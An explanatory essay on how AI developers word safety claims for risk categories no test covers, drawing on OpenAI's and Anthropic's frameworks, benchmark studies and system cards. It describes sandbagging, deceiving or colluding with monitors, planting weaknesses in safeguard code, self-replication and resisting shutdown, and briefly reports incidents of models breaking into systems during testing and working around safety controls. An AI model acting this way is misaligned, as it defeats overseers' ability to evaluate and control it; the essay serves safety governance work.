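# Making safety claims about AI risks that no test covers

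## Risks that are named but have no test

Companies that build large AI models make safety claims, which are statements that a model's risk in some category is acceptably low under stated conditions of use. A risk category is a named kind of harm that the model might cause or enable, such as cyberattack or the manipulation of voters. Developers usually set out their claims in a system card, a document published with the model that reports its tests, limits and safeguards. They often also have a standing policy on which risks they look for and what they will do if they find one. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation organisation METR, several companies began publishing such policies in September 2023, and sixteen committed to doing so at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

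Naming a risk is much easier than measuring it. An untested category is a risk that people have identified but that no evaluation can show whether a given model poses. For example, anyone can describe a model that quietly works around its own safeguards, but the description can't be used to tell whether a particular model would do so. The developer must still decide whether to release the model and what to write in its card. These decisions have had consequences, as ChatGPT's period of flattery in 2025 and the break-outs by AI agents in 2026 showed.

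### From a named risk to a safety claim

Where a test exists, a developer gets from the risk to the claim in a few steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on the most severe harms, describes these steps for biological weapons. The first is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how the harm could happen, including the actor, the means and the damage. In OpenAI's threat model, a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) makes a known biological agent with help that the tools of 2021 could not have given. Specialists then write a test set, a fixed collection of prompts or tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI's questions cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include troubleshooting laboratory work.

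OpenAI decides in advance what score would suggest that a model has reached the danger threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group receives the results and can judge the model to be below the threshold, judge it to be above, or ask for a closer look. This may involve laboratory trials or red-teaming, in which people or programs try to make the model misbehave without using a fixed list of prompts. The group makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, who decide what to do. A model at the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at "Critical" needs them during development.

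A low score supports a safety claim by ruling out a danger. The argument is that a model able to guide a novice to a weapon would have done well on the questions, so a model that did badly cannot guide the novice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes the same reasoning for the safety cases of current systems. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

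The inference is only as good as the capability elicitation behind it, which means using prompting, tools, training or long attempts to draw out the most a model can do. OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use. That caution concerns the quality of a test, but when a risk has no test at all, nothing connects the threat model to the decision.

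### Three ways for a test to be missing

A named risk often goes untested because nobody has built a test for it. To find out whether a model would sabotage its overseers, an evaluator has to give it a realistic opportunity and then tell sabotage from an honest mistake. OpenAI says it left some forms of autonomy out of its main list because the threat models are not yet mature. In that case the difficulty comes earlier, because test writers don't know what to put in a test until someone has worked out how the harm would happen.

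Some tests exist but are no longer informative. Many evaluations can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't confirm one. A model that fails basic questions about laboratory work presumably can't coach a novice through that work, but a model that answers all of them may or may not be able to, since coaching is harder than answering. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, says that some of the company's own evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't show it has. Once every new model passes such a test, it no longer separates safe models from dangerous ones. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold for this reason, without direct evidence that they were.

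Testing for nuclear weapons risk faces a different obstacle: secrecy. Basic information about weapon design is public, but the expertise needed to make a working device is classified. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that nobody can fully study the subject outside a classified setting, and the 2026 document repeats the 2025 wording on classification almost unchanged. A company without access to the secrets can't write the hard questions or grade the answers. OpenAI does measure whether its models refuse requests for help with building weapons, but a refusal rate doesn't measure how much a model could help someone who got past the refusal.

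The remedies also differ. If no test exists, researchers need to develop one. If a test has become too easy, they need to build a harder one, which may also become too easy. If secrecy prevents testing, the company cannot solve the problem alone and needs a government willing to do the testing or share what it knows.

### OpenAI's tracked and research categories

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025, is the clearest case of a developer sorting risks by whether it can measure them. It deals only with severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with measurement at every covered release and safeguards in preparation, if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

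- **Plausible**: there is an identifiable causal path from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable**: OpenAI can build or adopt evaluations that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe**: a plausible threat model within the area ends in severe harm.
- **Net new**: nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, or at that cost, with the tools of about 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable**: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

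Three areas qualified: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

Four of the five criteria concern the harm, but "measurable" concerns the state of the science. A risk could be plausible, severe, new and irreversible and still go untracked because nobody knows how to test for it. OpenAI may make a capability a Research Category if it misses the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. There were five of these categories in April 2025, and the company undertakes to develop threat models and evaluations for them and to publish summaries of its findings "where feasible".

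| Research Category | What the model would be able or inclined to do | Planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, enough for a severe harm such as a cyberattack, without human direction | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require a safeguards report on misalignment |
| Sandbagging | Perform differently on evaluations than under real conditions, which makes the results invalid | Use elicitation that overcomes the sandbagging, or assume a cautious upper bound on the true result |
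| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together amount to severe harm | Turn the area into a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers, collude with models that monitor it, or plant weaknesses in safeguard code | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require safeguards that hold up against the capability or tendency discovered |
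| Nuclear and radiological | Enable a radiological threat, or significantly speed up a nuclear one, without detection | Heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government |

Several of these responses depend on the measurements that are missing. The response for undermining safeguards applies to a tendency that OpenAI has "discovered", but the table does not explain how OpenAI would discover it. The plan for replication is to promote the category, which requires a test first. Only the response for sandbagging, a cautious upper bound, gives OpenAI something to assume without a measurement, and someone still has to estimate the bound. Sandbagging also makes results in the Tracked Categories unreliable, because a model may underperform on those tests on purpose.

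OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing and its capability evaluations for each Tracked Category when it releases a major model, but it makes no equivalent model-by-model promise for the Research Categories.

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, which had covered it in an earlier version. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, described the change as OpenAI no longer considering mass manipulation and disinformation a critical risk. OpenAI said that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risks do not fit its criteria for severe harm. It did not cite a lack of tests. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead handles these risks through its rules on model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying with its products, and investigations of misuse. None of these measures commits OpenAI to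 testing how persuasive each new model is before release.

### Changes since April 2025

OpenAI appears not to have published a third version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. However, its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, brought manipulation back as one of four risk areas. The framework sets out three tiers of increasingly dangerous models for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring for influence operations after release to evaluating models beforehand.

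Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, includes much of what the Research Categories covered. Its middle tier, for example, describes a model that can reliably evade detection across a variety of evaluation methods. These tiers are also exploratory, except for self-improvement. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach when it announced the newer document, so the new document did not replace the old one.

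OpenAI is preparing a larger revision of the framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it promised to "evolve" the framework after one of its models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and another, Astra, showed signs of Critical ability in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) called this a rewrite in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI was still using the existing thresholds two weeks later, when its *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first model at the Critical level. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* mentioned a framework in preparation that would codify safety documentation for training runs. OpenAI has not yet said publicly whether that framework will keep "Measurable" as a condition for tracking a risk.

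### What the public tests cover

The gap extends beyond one company's policy. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared widely used test sets with the EU Code of Practice, which sets out what the AI Act requires of developers whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks. The Code lists thirteen capabilities and nine propensities, or behavioural tendencies, relevant to those risks.

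To see which tests developers use, the team went through the technical reports and model cards of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google. They excluded tests of pure coding or mathematics and kept five question sets: MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (social bias), Big Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), CommonsenseQA, and TruthfulQA (common falsehoods). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set written by subject experts, for a total of 194,955 questions.

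That is too many to label by hand, so a language model did most of the labelling. Human experts first marked 597 questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. Of the three models the team tried on this sample, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. The team then used it to classify the whole collection.

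Three of the thirteen capabilities had no questions: evading human oversight; self-replication, self-improvement or modifying one's own implementation; and automated AI research and development. There were five questions on autonomy, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and 31 on offensive cyber capabilities. More than 100,000 questions counted as tests of the tendency to hallucinate, largely because the method treats a wrong answer to an ordinary exam question as a hallucination.

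The zeros are not very surprising, because the corpus consists of six collections of mostly exam-style questions, where self-replication is unlikely to appear, and contains no agent tests, in which a model acts with tools over many steps. It also leaves out SecureBio, a biology test that the team's survey found in use at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the figure of 17 understates what those two companies check. The labelling has a weakness too, since a sample of 597 from this corpus probably held few or no questions about evading oversight. If so, the agreement scores are little evidence of whether the judge would have recognised one. The study still shows that a developer could report excellent results on all the standard public tests of 2025 and have no evidence about loss of control.

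Tests built specifically for safety do only slightly better. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 of them and found that 170 (81%) check only for predefined and well-understood risks. Another 33 look for behaviour that people anticipate but do not yet understand, for example by generating new attacks automatically. Only 72 of the 210 specify the risks they leave uncovered, which makes it hard to tell from a benchmark which categories remain untested.

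By September 2026, a public dashboard scored models on loss of control. For *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) drew 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks, sorted them under the Code's four systemic risks, which include loss of control, and ran them on 18 models. Each item appears in its original form, in reworded versions, and inside a simulated deployment with a system prompt, invented documents and some pressure to complete the task. Scores are out of 100, and higher scores mean safer behaviour. Anthropic's models score about 75 for loss of control and Mistral's about 25.

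The evidence behind those numbers is thin. Two AI judges each graded the same 12,039 responses, of which 550 concerned loss of control and 6,605 concerned manipulation. Human raters checked the judges on only five of the 550. Emmerson and colleagues call the coverage uneven and warn that some harms may be weakly represented or absent. Before any weighting for capability, the dashboard's score reflects propensity, meaning how readily a model does the harmful thing when someone asks or the situation pushes it to. The three categories that Prandi and colleagues found empty instead concern what a model can do, and a model that declines to deceive its overseers in a simulated office may still be able to deceive them.

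### Four views on what to do

People disagree about what a developer should do with a finished model when a category of risk has no test. Some think developers should claim only what they have tested and say openly what they haven't. Others take a stricter position: developers should treat an untested risk as present, and apply the safeguards that a bad test result would have triggered, until someone can rule it out. A third group thinks developers can argue for safety from evidence other than a test set, such as open-ended probing, expert judgement, comparison with earlier models, or experience after release. A fourth group favours releasing the model in stages, to a few users and then to more, so that problems the tests missed are found while the damage is still small.

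## The view that developers should claim only what they tested

People use a developer's safety claims to decide how far to rely on a model, so supporters of this view hold that a claim should be no stronger than the evidence for it. A developer that has tested for a risk should report the result and the conclusion it supports. If it has no test for a risk, it should write "not tested" beside the risk's name and give no verdict. Readers can then see that they have no grounds to conclude that the model is dangerous or that the developer expects it to be safe.

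One argument for this view is that what a card leaves out can mislead readers. If a card reports good results on ten risks and omits an eleventh, many readers will assume that the developer checked everything important. Only the developer knows which tests it never ran, so only the developer can correct that impression. It can do so easily, because writing "not tested" requires no new science. The entry helps both people who want safeguards against every unmeasured risk and people who would accept expert judgement in place of a test, since both need to know which risks are unmeasured.

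Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares AI testing with the history of drug approval. Regulators at first treated a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence that a drug was safe. After failures such as thalidomide, medicine moved to trials large enough to detect the relevant harms, with plans registered in advance. Doctors kept using trials, but a trial now supports a claim only in proportion to its power to detect harm. Kaur wants the same rule for AI, and argues against both developers who read too much into safety benchmarks and people who think the benchmarks are nearly worthless.

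### From the model card to Kaur's template

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes it as a short document to accompany a trained model, covering the model's details, intended use, evaluation data and ethical considerations. Stating the intended use already limits a claim, since readers have no reason to extend the results to other uses. OpenAI kept some of that modesty in its 2023 card for GPT-4, warning that the card was not comprehensive and that its examples did not show the full breadth of possible harms.

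Later cards served a larger purpose, which was to justify a release. Anthropic's 2025 card for the Claude 4 models was 124 pages long. Samadi compared eight release documents from four American developers and found that developers commonly compress their internal results into a scorecard or a threshold label, tie the label to a named company policy, and add selected tables and caveats. Samadi points out that readers may remember such a label and forget the method that produced it. OpenAI, for example, rated GPT-4o's overall risk "medium" because of its score for persuasion, a category OpenAI has since dropped.

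Kaur's reporting template is meant to tie claims to results. It applies to null results, where a test or search finds no harm. The developer fills it in once for each risk category and each model, before using the result in a safety case. The table below describes the main fields in plain words, and its last column extends the template to a category with no test.

| Field | What the developer states | If no test exists |
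|---|---|---|
| Harm category | The harm, and the threat model that the test represents | The developer can still fill this in |
| Procedure and trial unit | Whether it used fixed prompts or an adaptive search, and what counts as one trial | None |
| Trials and harmful outcomes | Exact whole numbers for both, counted in the same unit | None |
| Upper bound | The highest harm rate that is still consistent with the result, at 95% confidence | No bound |
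| Detection rates | How often the procedure finds harm in a model known to be dangerous, and how often in an acceptable one | Unknown |
| Evidence required | How strong the result must be, given the cost of a wrong release and the odds of danger beforehand | The developer can still fill this in |
| Claim licensed | The strongest statement that the design supports | None |
| Feasibility | Whether the harm may be too rare for any affordable test to certify its absence | A judgement, plus any other evidence in use |

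The definition of a trial matters because the number of trials is easy to inflate. An expert who sends a model a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last answer, has run one trial by Kaur's count. A second trial requires starting again with a different operator or random seed. Prompts written to the same pattern also tend to get similar responses, so the template calls for the developer's estimate of how much this reduces the effective sample size.

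To measure how often its tests catch a dangerous property, a developer needs a positive control, a model known to have that property. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures catch them, and that nobody can weigh a null result without that rate. Such a model is hard to build for the risk categories discussed here, because it would have to undermine the developer's safeguards in a realistic way.

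The "claim licensed" field is for the highest step the test can support on a ladder of claims. Suppose a developer runs 520 prompts and sees no harmful output. If a dangerous model would produce the harm about once in 100 prompts, Kaur calculates that the developer can claim a tenfold shift in the odds towards acceptable risk. If it would produce the harm once in 10,000, the developer can claim only that the rate is probably below one in 174. Kaur thinks the card should then give that bound rather than just report that the testers saw no harmful outputs.

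Some harms may be too rare for any affordable number of trials to detect. For these, Kaur asks the developer to declare that null results can't certify the category as safe, and to list the other evidence it relies on. The template is therefore less strict than a rule against all untested claims, because a developer may cite expert judgement or experience with earlier models if it labels them as such.

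Kaur also proposes that developers register their harm categories and decision criteria before they decide on a release. This would keep developers from leaving out an awkward category by not filling in a form for it, which no template can prevent on its own.

### What developers publish about their gaps

Some entries in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, come close to what the disclosure view asks for. The entry on manipulation, for example, describes a test, its result and why Anthropic drew no conclusion from it. Anthropic had the model run simulated influence campaigns, and a version without safeguards scored in the range the company associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appears to have become too easy and the targets were simulated people.

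However, withholding a verdict also suited the developer, because the score, taken at face value, suggested danger. A rule against claiming more than the evidence supports applies to claims of danger as well as claims of safety, so a developer can use it to set aside a bad result.

Anthropic also plans to retire a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade screening at gene-synthesis companies. Mythos 5.1 met all five of the test's criteria for one pathogen out of ten. But Anthropic doubts that the scores predict whether a design would work biologically, and notes that the grading may reject some valid approaches. Retiring a poor test is sensible, but on the disclosure view, later cards should still list the risk and mark it as untested. Otherwise readers can't tell whether the problem was solved or the test was retired.

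Other parts of the card are closer to a general assurance. Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) as "low", up from "very low", after recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. In the summary, Anthropic also reports that monitoring of the model's use inside the company found no sandbagging and no long-term strategic deception, but does not estimate how often the monitoring would have caught either, the detection rate Kaur asks for. Anthropic does discuss possible blind spots in its automated audit later in the card.

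The card's table of contents has sections on chemical and biological weapons but none on nuclear or radiological ones, which OpenAI lists among its Research Categories. Anthropic may cover them under a broader heading, such as harmful requests, but readers can't tell from the contents whether Anthropic tested for them.

Even when a card reports many results, it can be hard to see how the developer got from them to its verdict. Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their submissions without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model falls short of the company's second threshold for biological risk, but asked what score would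 have crossed it. In Kaur's terms, Anthropic had reported the result without the evidence required.

Anthropic's verdict on automated AI research was easier for outsiders to challenge because the company had published a criterion with a number in it. In September it had said that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold because the model was not close to replacing Anthropic's researchers and because the company had seen no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it could attribute to AI. Mowshowitz rejected the similar verdict on Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3.

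A developer can disclose a bad result and still play it down. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research centre Simula, examined the card for an earlier model in the series. The card included a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers objected that Anthropic had put this finding under a reassuring headline. They found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, and credited Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google on some other points. The criticism illustrates an incentive problem, because critics can quote only the bad news that a developer publishes, and a developer that publishes less may therefore be criticised less.

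OpenAI opened its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra by reporting a dangerous ability. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra needs no step-by-step human help to discover new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and work out how to attack through them. A developer can support a finding like that with a demonstration, but a claim that a model lacks an ability needs a test that would have revealed it. OpenAI (2026) also keeps a dated list of changes to the card, which helps readers see which version of a test a claim depends on. On 22 September, for example, it noted that it had updated some alignment evaluations and added Astra's results on the new versions.

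Outside testers could in principle report gaps that a developer leaves out, but the developer controls its own system card. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI had the final say over what appeared in its system cards, including excerpts from outside reports. Evaluators who tested a model before release could publish separately after OpenAI reviewed and possibly redacted their work, and METR published a full report under these terms.

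Google DeepMind split its account of Gemini 3 Pro across three documents. In the short model card, the company states that the model reached none of its Critical Capability Levels, its thresholds for severe risk. A separate report defines the levels and gives the reasons for the conclusion in each area, including harmful manipulation, and a third document explains the methods. Samadi thinks a set of documents can be as good as one long one if readers can navigate it. But many people will see only the card, which gives one general assurance for every category, however strong or weak the test behind it.

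Meta, by contrast, made its case for Muse Spark in a single long report. It judged that the model's chemistry and biology abilities were probably high-risk before safeguards, and that the remaining risk was acceptable with safeguards in place. Samadi credits Meta with separating what the model can do from what the finished product allows, but warns that so much detail can make readers confident before they understand its limits.

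Many Chinese AI models are released without any safety disclosure. SemiAnalysis, a California research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* that the firm found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 of them. It found published, model-specific safety results for 31, and only nine of those results were available at or before launch.

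The developers may have run tests privately, and the 857 releases from nine companies must include many minor variants, which would rarely get their own safety report anywhere. There is also no equivalent count for Western developers, so this one can't be used to compare the two industries. But most of these releases have no public safety document, so the question of how to word an untested category hardly arises for them.

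### Missing counts and low transparency scores

When developers report a test, they often leave out what readers need to interpret it. Kaur searched nine public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta for results on how often a model did something harmful. Only one result included both an exact numerator and an exact denominator, and none included the information needed to judge how far the responses depended on one another.

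Kaur's discussion of Anthropic's 2023 card for Claude 2 shows why the details matter. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. But it had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in total, and four is the number of prompts. Users receive responses, but nobody can calculate the rate of harmful responses from the published figures.

Kaur calls the review preliminary, and its nine documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so it doesn't describe current cards. Anthropic's September 2026 card gives some exact counts, such as the one pathogen out of ten. But in the card's summary, Anthropic reports that the model worked around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, without giving the number of cases or completions.

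Broader measures of openness have also been discouraging. For Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports an average score of 40 out of 100, significantly lower than the year before. The researchers changed the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, which may explain part of the fall. The index also covers topics like training data and environmental impact, so a company could improve its score without saying more about untested risks.

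The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, one company each from the United States, China and Europe. The grades cover safety practice as a whole. Neither index directly measures how often developers admit that they have no test.

Official guidance on reporting is closer to what Kaur wants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has drafted guidance on benchmark evaluations, AI 800-2. Samadi summarises it as saying that evaluators should define what they intend to measure, document how they intend to use the results, and qualify the claims they base on those results. Samadi uses the guidance as a yardstick for good documentation because it does not bind private developers.

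### Two ways to describe the same gap

Suppose a developer has no test of whether its model would undermine its own safeguards. It could write the following, every word of which might be true:

> We assessed the model under our safety framework before release, with help from outside experts. It did not reach the threshold for severe harm in any category we track.

The developer doesn't track the undermining of safeguards, so the second sentence has no bearing on that risk. Few readers would notice, because the phrase "any category that we track" sounds thorough and they would have to look up the framework to learn what it leaves out. The developer also mentions outside experts, which adds to the reassurance, but doesn't specify what they examined.

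A disclosure that avoids the problem needs only a few more sentences:

> We have not tested whether this model would undermine safeguards. We have no evaluation that can show whether it would deceive the systems that monitor it or weaken the code that restricts it. Our staff used the model for six weeks and reported no such behaviour, but we do not know how often they would have noticed it. We make no claim about this risk. We decided to release the model without evidence that the risk is low.

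This version names the risk and describes the behaviour, so a reader can tell what is missing. It also reports the one piece of relevant experience without presenting it as a result. The last sentence separates the decision to release from the evidence about the risk, and it is the sentence a company's lawyers would be most likely to remove.

### Attackers and release decisions

Publishing a gap in testing might show attackers where to look, but how much it helps them depends on the gap. If a developer admits that it has no test for manipulation, a propagandist learns only that nobody has measured how persuasive the model is, and he can judge that by trying it. Naming a language in which the developer has never tested its filters would help attackers more, because it would point to a probable weakness in a defence.

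Developers can often publish the first kind of gap and withhold the details of the second. Rishi Bommasani, one of the transparency index's researchers, explains in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the group chose indicators where disclosure should not make misuse easier. On some of them, a company can withhold information and still earn the point. Anthropic similarly published a redacted version of its August 2026 risk report. The need to keep details secret is a weaker reason to omit a category's name, particularly when the developer's public framework already lists that category.

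The more serious objection is that disclosure doesn't settle whether to release the model. Two companies could publish identical "not tested" entries, and one could release its model while the other waited. Supporters can correctly reply that the view concerns claims, and that a release decision also depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, but the developer still has to make that decision.

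Kaur's template offers some help because it includes how bad a wrong release would be and how likely danger seemed beforehand. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, release makes sense only when the odds of danger are at most one to 100. In an untested category, no test result has changed the odds, so a developer that releases the model under this rule must already have believed the odds were that low. It could publish that belief and its reasons, so that readers could see that the release depended on a prior judgement and could dispute it.

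Disclosure alone also gives developers an incentive not to build tests. A test result may oblige a developer to add safeguards or delay the release, while a developer that has no test only needs to disclose that. Anthropic avoided this problem when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It disclosed that it had not determined whether the model crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Because it could not rule this out, it applied the stricter protections that crossing the threshold would have required.

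## The view that an untested risk should be treated as present

Developers normally add strict safeguards only after a test shows that a model is dangerous. Anthropic added them to Claude Opus 4 without such a result, and supporters of precaution want every developer to do the same whenever it cannot rule out a severe harm.

The main argument for this view is that wrongly assuming a risk is present does much less harm than wrongly assuming it is absent. An unnecessary safeguard costs money and annoys some users, but the developer can remove it later, whereas nobody can undo an epidemic. Safeguards also take months to build, so a developer that waits for proof may have nothing ready when it arrives. Precaution removes the incentive to avoid testing, which disclosure leaves in place, because a developer that must add expensive safeguards when a test is missing has a reason to pay for a test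 that might lift them.

### What a safeguard is worth

A developer can compare the cost of a safeguard with the damage it is likely to prevent. It should add the safeguard when:

probability of harm × damage × share prevented > cost of the safeguard

Suppose the harm would cause $10 billion of damage, and a safeguard costing $20 million would prevent half of it. If the probability of harm is 1%, the safeguard is worth $50 million and the developer should add it. At 0.1%, it is worth only $5 million, so the developer should not add it. The safeguard breaks even at 0.4%. In an untested category, there is no test result from which to estimate the probability, and one reasonable person could easily put it above 0.4% while another puts it below.

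The exact probability matters less when the potential damage is very large. If the damage is $200 billion, the scale of loss that OpenAI's framework addresses, the break-even probability falls to 0.02%, or one in 5,000, and a developer would have to be very confident that the harm won't occur to justify skipping the safeguard. This is a good argument for precaution against catastrophes, but for smaller harms the developer still has to guess the probability.

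Treating a risk as present is also stricter than the formula. The probability of harm is the chance that the model has a dangerous ability multiplied by the chance that the ability then leads to damage. If these are 10% and 5%, the probability of harm is 0.5% and the safeguard is worth $25 million, slightly more than it costs. If the developer assumes that the ability is present, the probability rises to 5% and the safeguard appears to be worth $250 million. Supporters can reply that the 10% is a guess by a company that wants to release its model, and that people outside the company would suffer most of the damage. It may be reasonable to deliberately overestimate a risk when the person estimating it has a motive to understate it.

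### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, already put the burden of proof on the company. Anthropic explained in May 2025 that a model needed stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), if it reached a danger threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was far enough below one. The relevant weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education.

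The previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was far enough below the threshold, but it had improved on some of the tasks that Anthropic used as proxies for weapons work. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to prepare ASL-3 protections for its next top model even if it had not established a need for them by then. It wanted to be ready, and it expected the first attempt to have faults.

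Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on the stand-in tasks. In one trial, it improved the quality of participants' plans for acquiring a biological weapon 2.53-fold over those of a group that had only the internet. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025) quotes Anthropic's judgement that this was "sufficiently close that we are unable to rule out ASL-3". Some outside red-teamers also found the model qualitatively different from any they had tested before. But Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 under the old protections, because that model's results did not approach the threshold.

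The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, separate language models that read Opus 4's inputs and outputs and block dangerous material. At first they covered only biological weapons. Anthropic also offered rewards for jailbreaks (prompting techniques that get around a model's protections) and limited how fast data could leave its systems, so a thief would need a long time to copy the model. The classifiers used moderate extra computing power and blocked some legitimate requests. Anthropic kept the option of removing the protections if it later found Opus 4 was below the threshold.

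Opus 4 was an easier case than an untested category because Anthropic lacked only a clear result. It already had a threat model, several tests and a prewritten standard for the safeguards.

### The zone of ambiguity

More than nine months later, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, even after a well-resourced randomised trial, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Holden Karnofsky led the rewrite of the policy that Anthropic published on 24 February 2026. Anthropic (2026) called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced the new policy. Its models pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials have also given ambiguous results, and they take so long that more powerful models are available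 by the time they finish.

A company can stay in this zone for a long time if it can sustain the safeguards, and Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. The next level was harder because people generally understood it to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something with a similar effect. Under a rule of assuming the worst until the evidence is clear, Anthropic might have had to stop for as long as the ambiguity lasted, and the rewrite removed that obligation.

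| | Before February 2026 | After the rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| If Anthropic can't put the required safeguards in place | It pauses development and release, with an exception if competitors lack similar safeguards | It promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead |
| Safeguards for much more capable models | A ladder of safety levels, with the upper ones largely undefined | A "strong argument" that the risk is under control, recommended for the whole industry |
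| Security against state-backed theft | Part of the company's own commitments | Part of the recommendations for the industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Those, plus a report on overall risk every three to six months and a list of safety goals |

Precaution therefore remains in the policy mainly as advice. Anthropic still thinks developers of very capable models should have to make a strong case for safety, but it no longer promises to hold itself to that standard unilaterally.

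Critics called this a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that nothing in the new version blocks the release of a finished model, and that Anthropic would presumably judge whether its own argument was strong.

Williams and Freund, writing for the governance institute GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, are less critical. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also describe a perverse incentive in the old version of the policy. Crossing a threshold would have triggered very costly measures, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Any precautionary rule has this weakness if the company that pays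 for the safeguards also decides whether it can rule out the risk.

The rewrite also changed which risks the policy covers. It added sabotage by AI systems, and Anthropic's own plan for that risk is to report on its models' abilities, behaviour and monitoring. As Williams and Freund point out, it dropped radiological and nuclear risks without explanation. The removal may be why the company's September 2026 system card has no section on those risks.

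### OpenAI's pause over Astra

OpenAI faced a similar decision before it released Astra. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Although it had not finished testing, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

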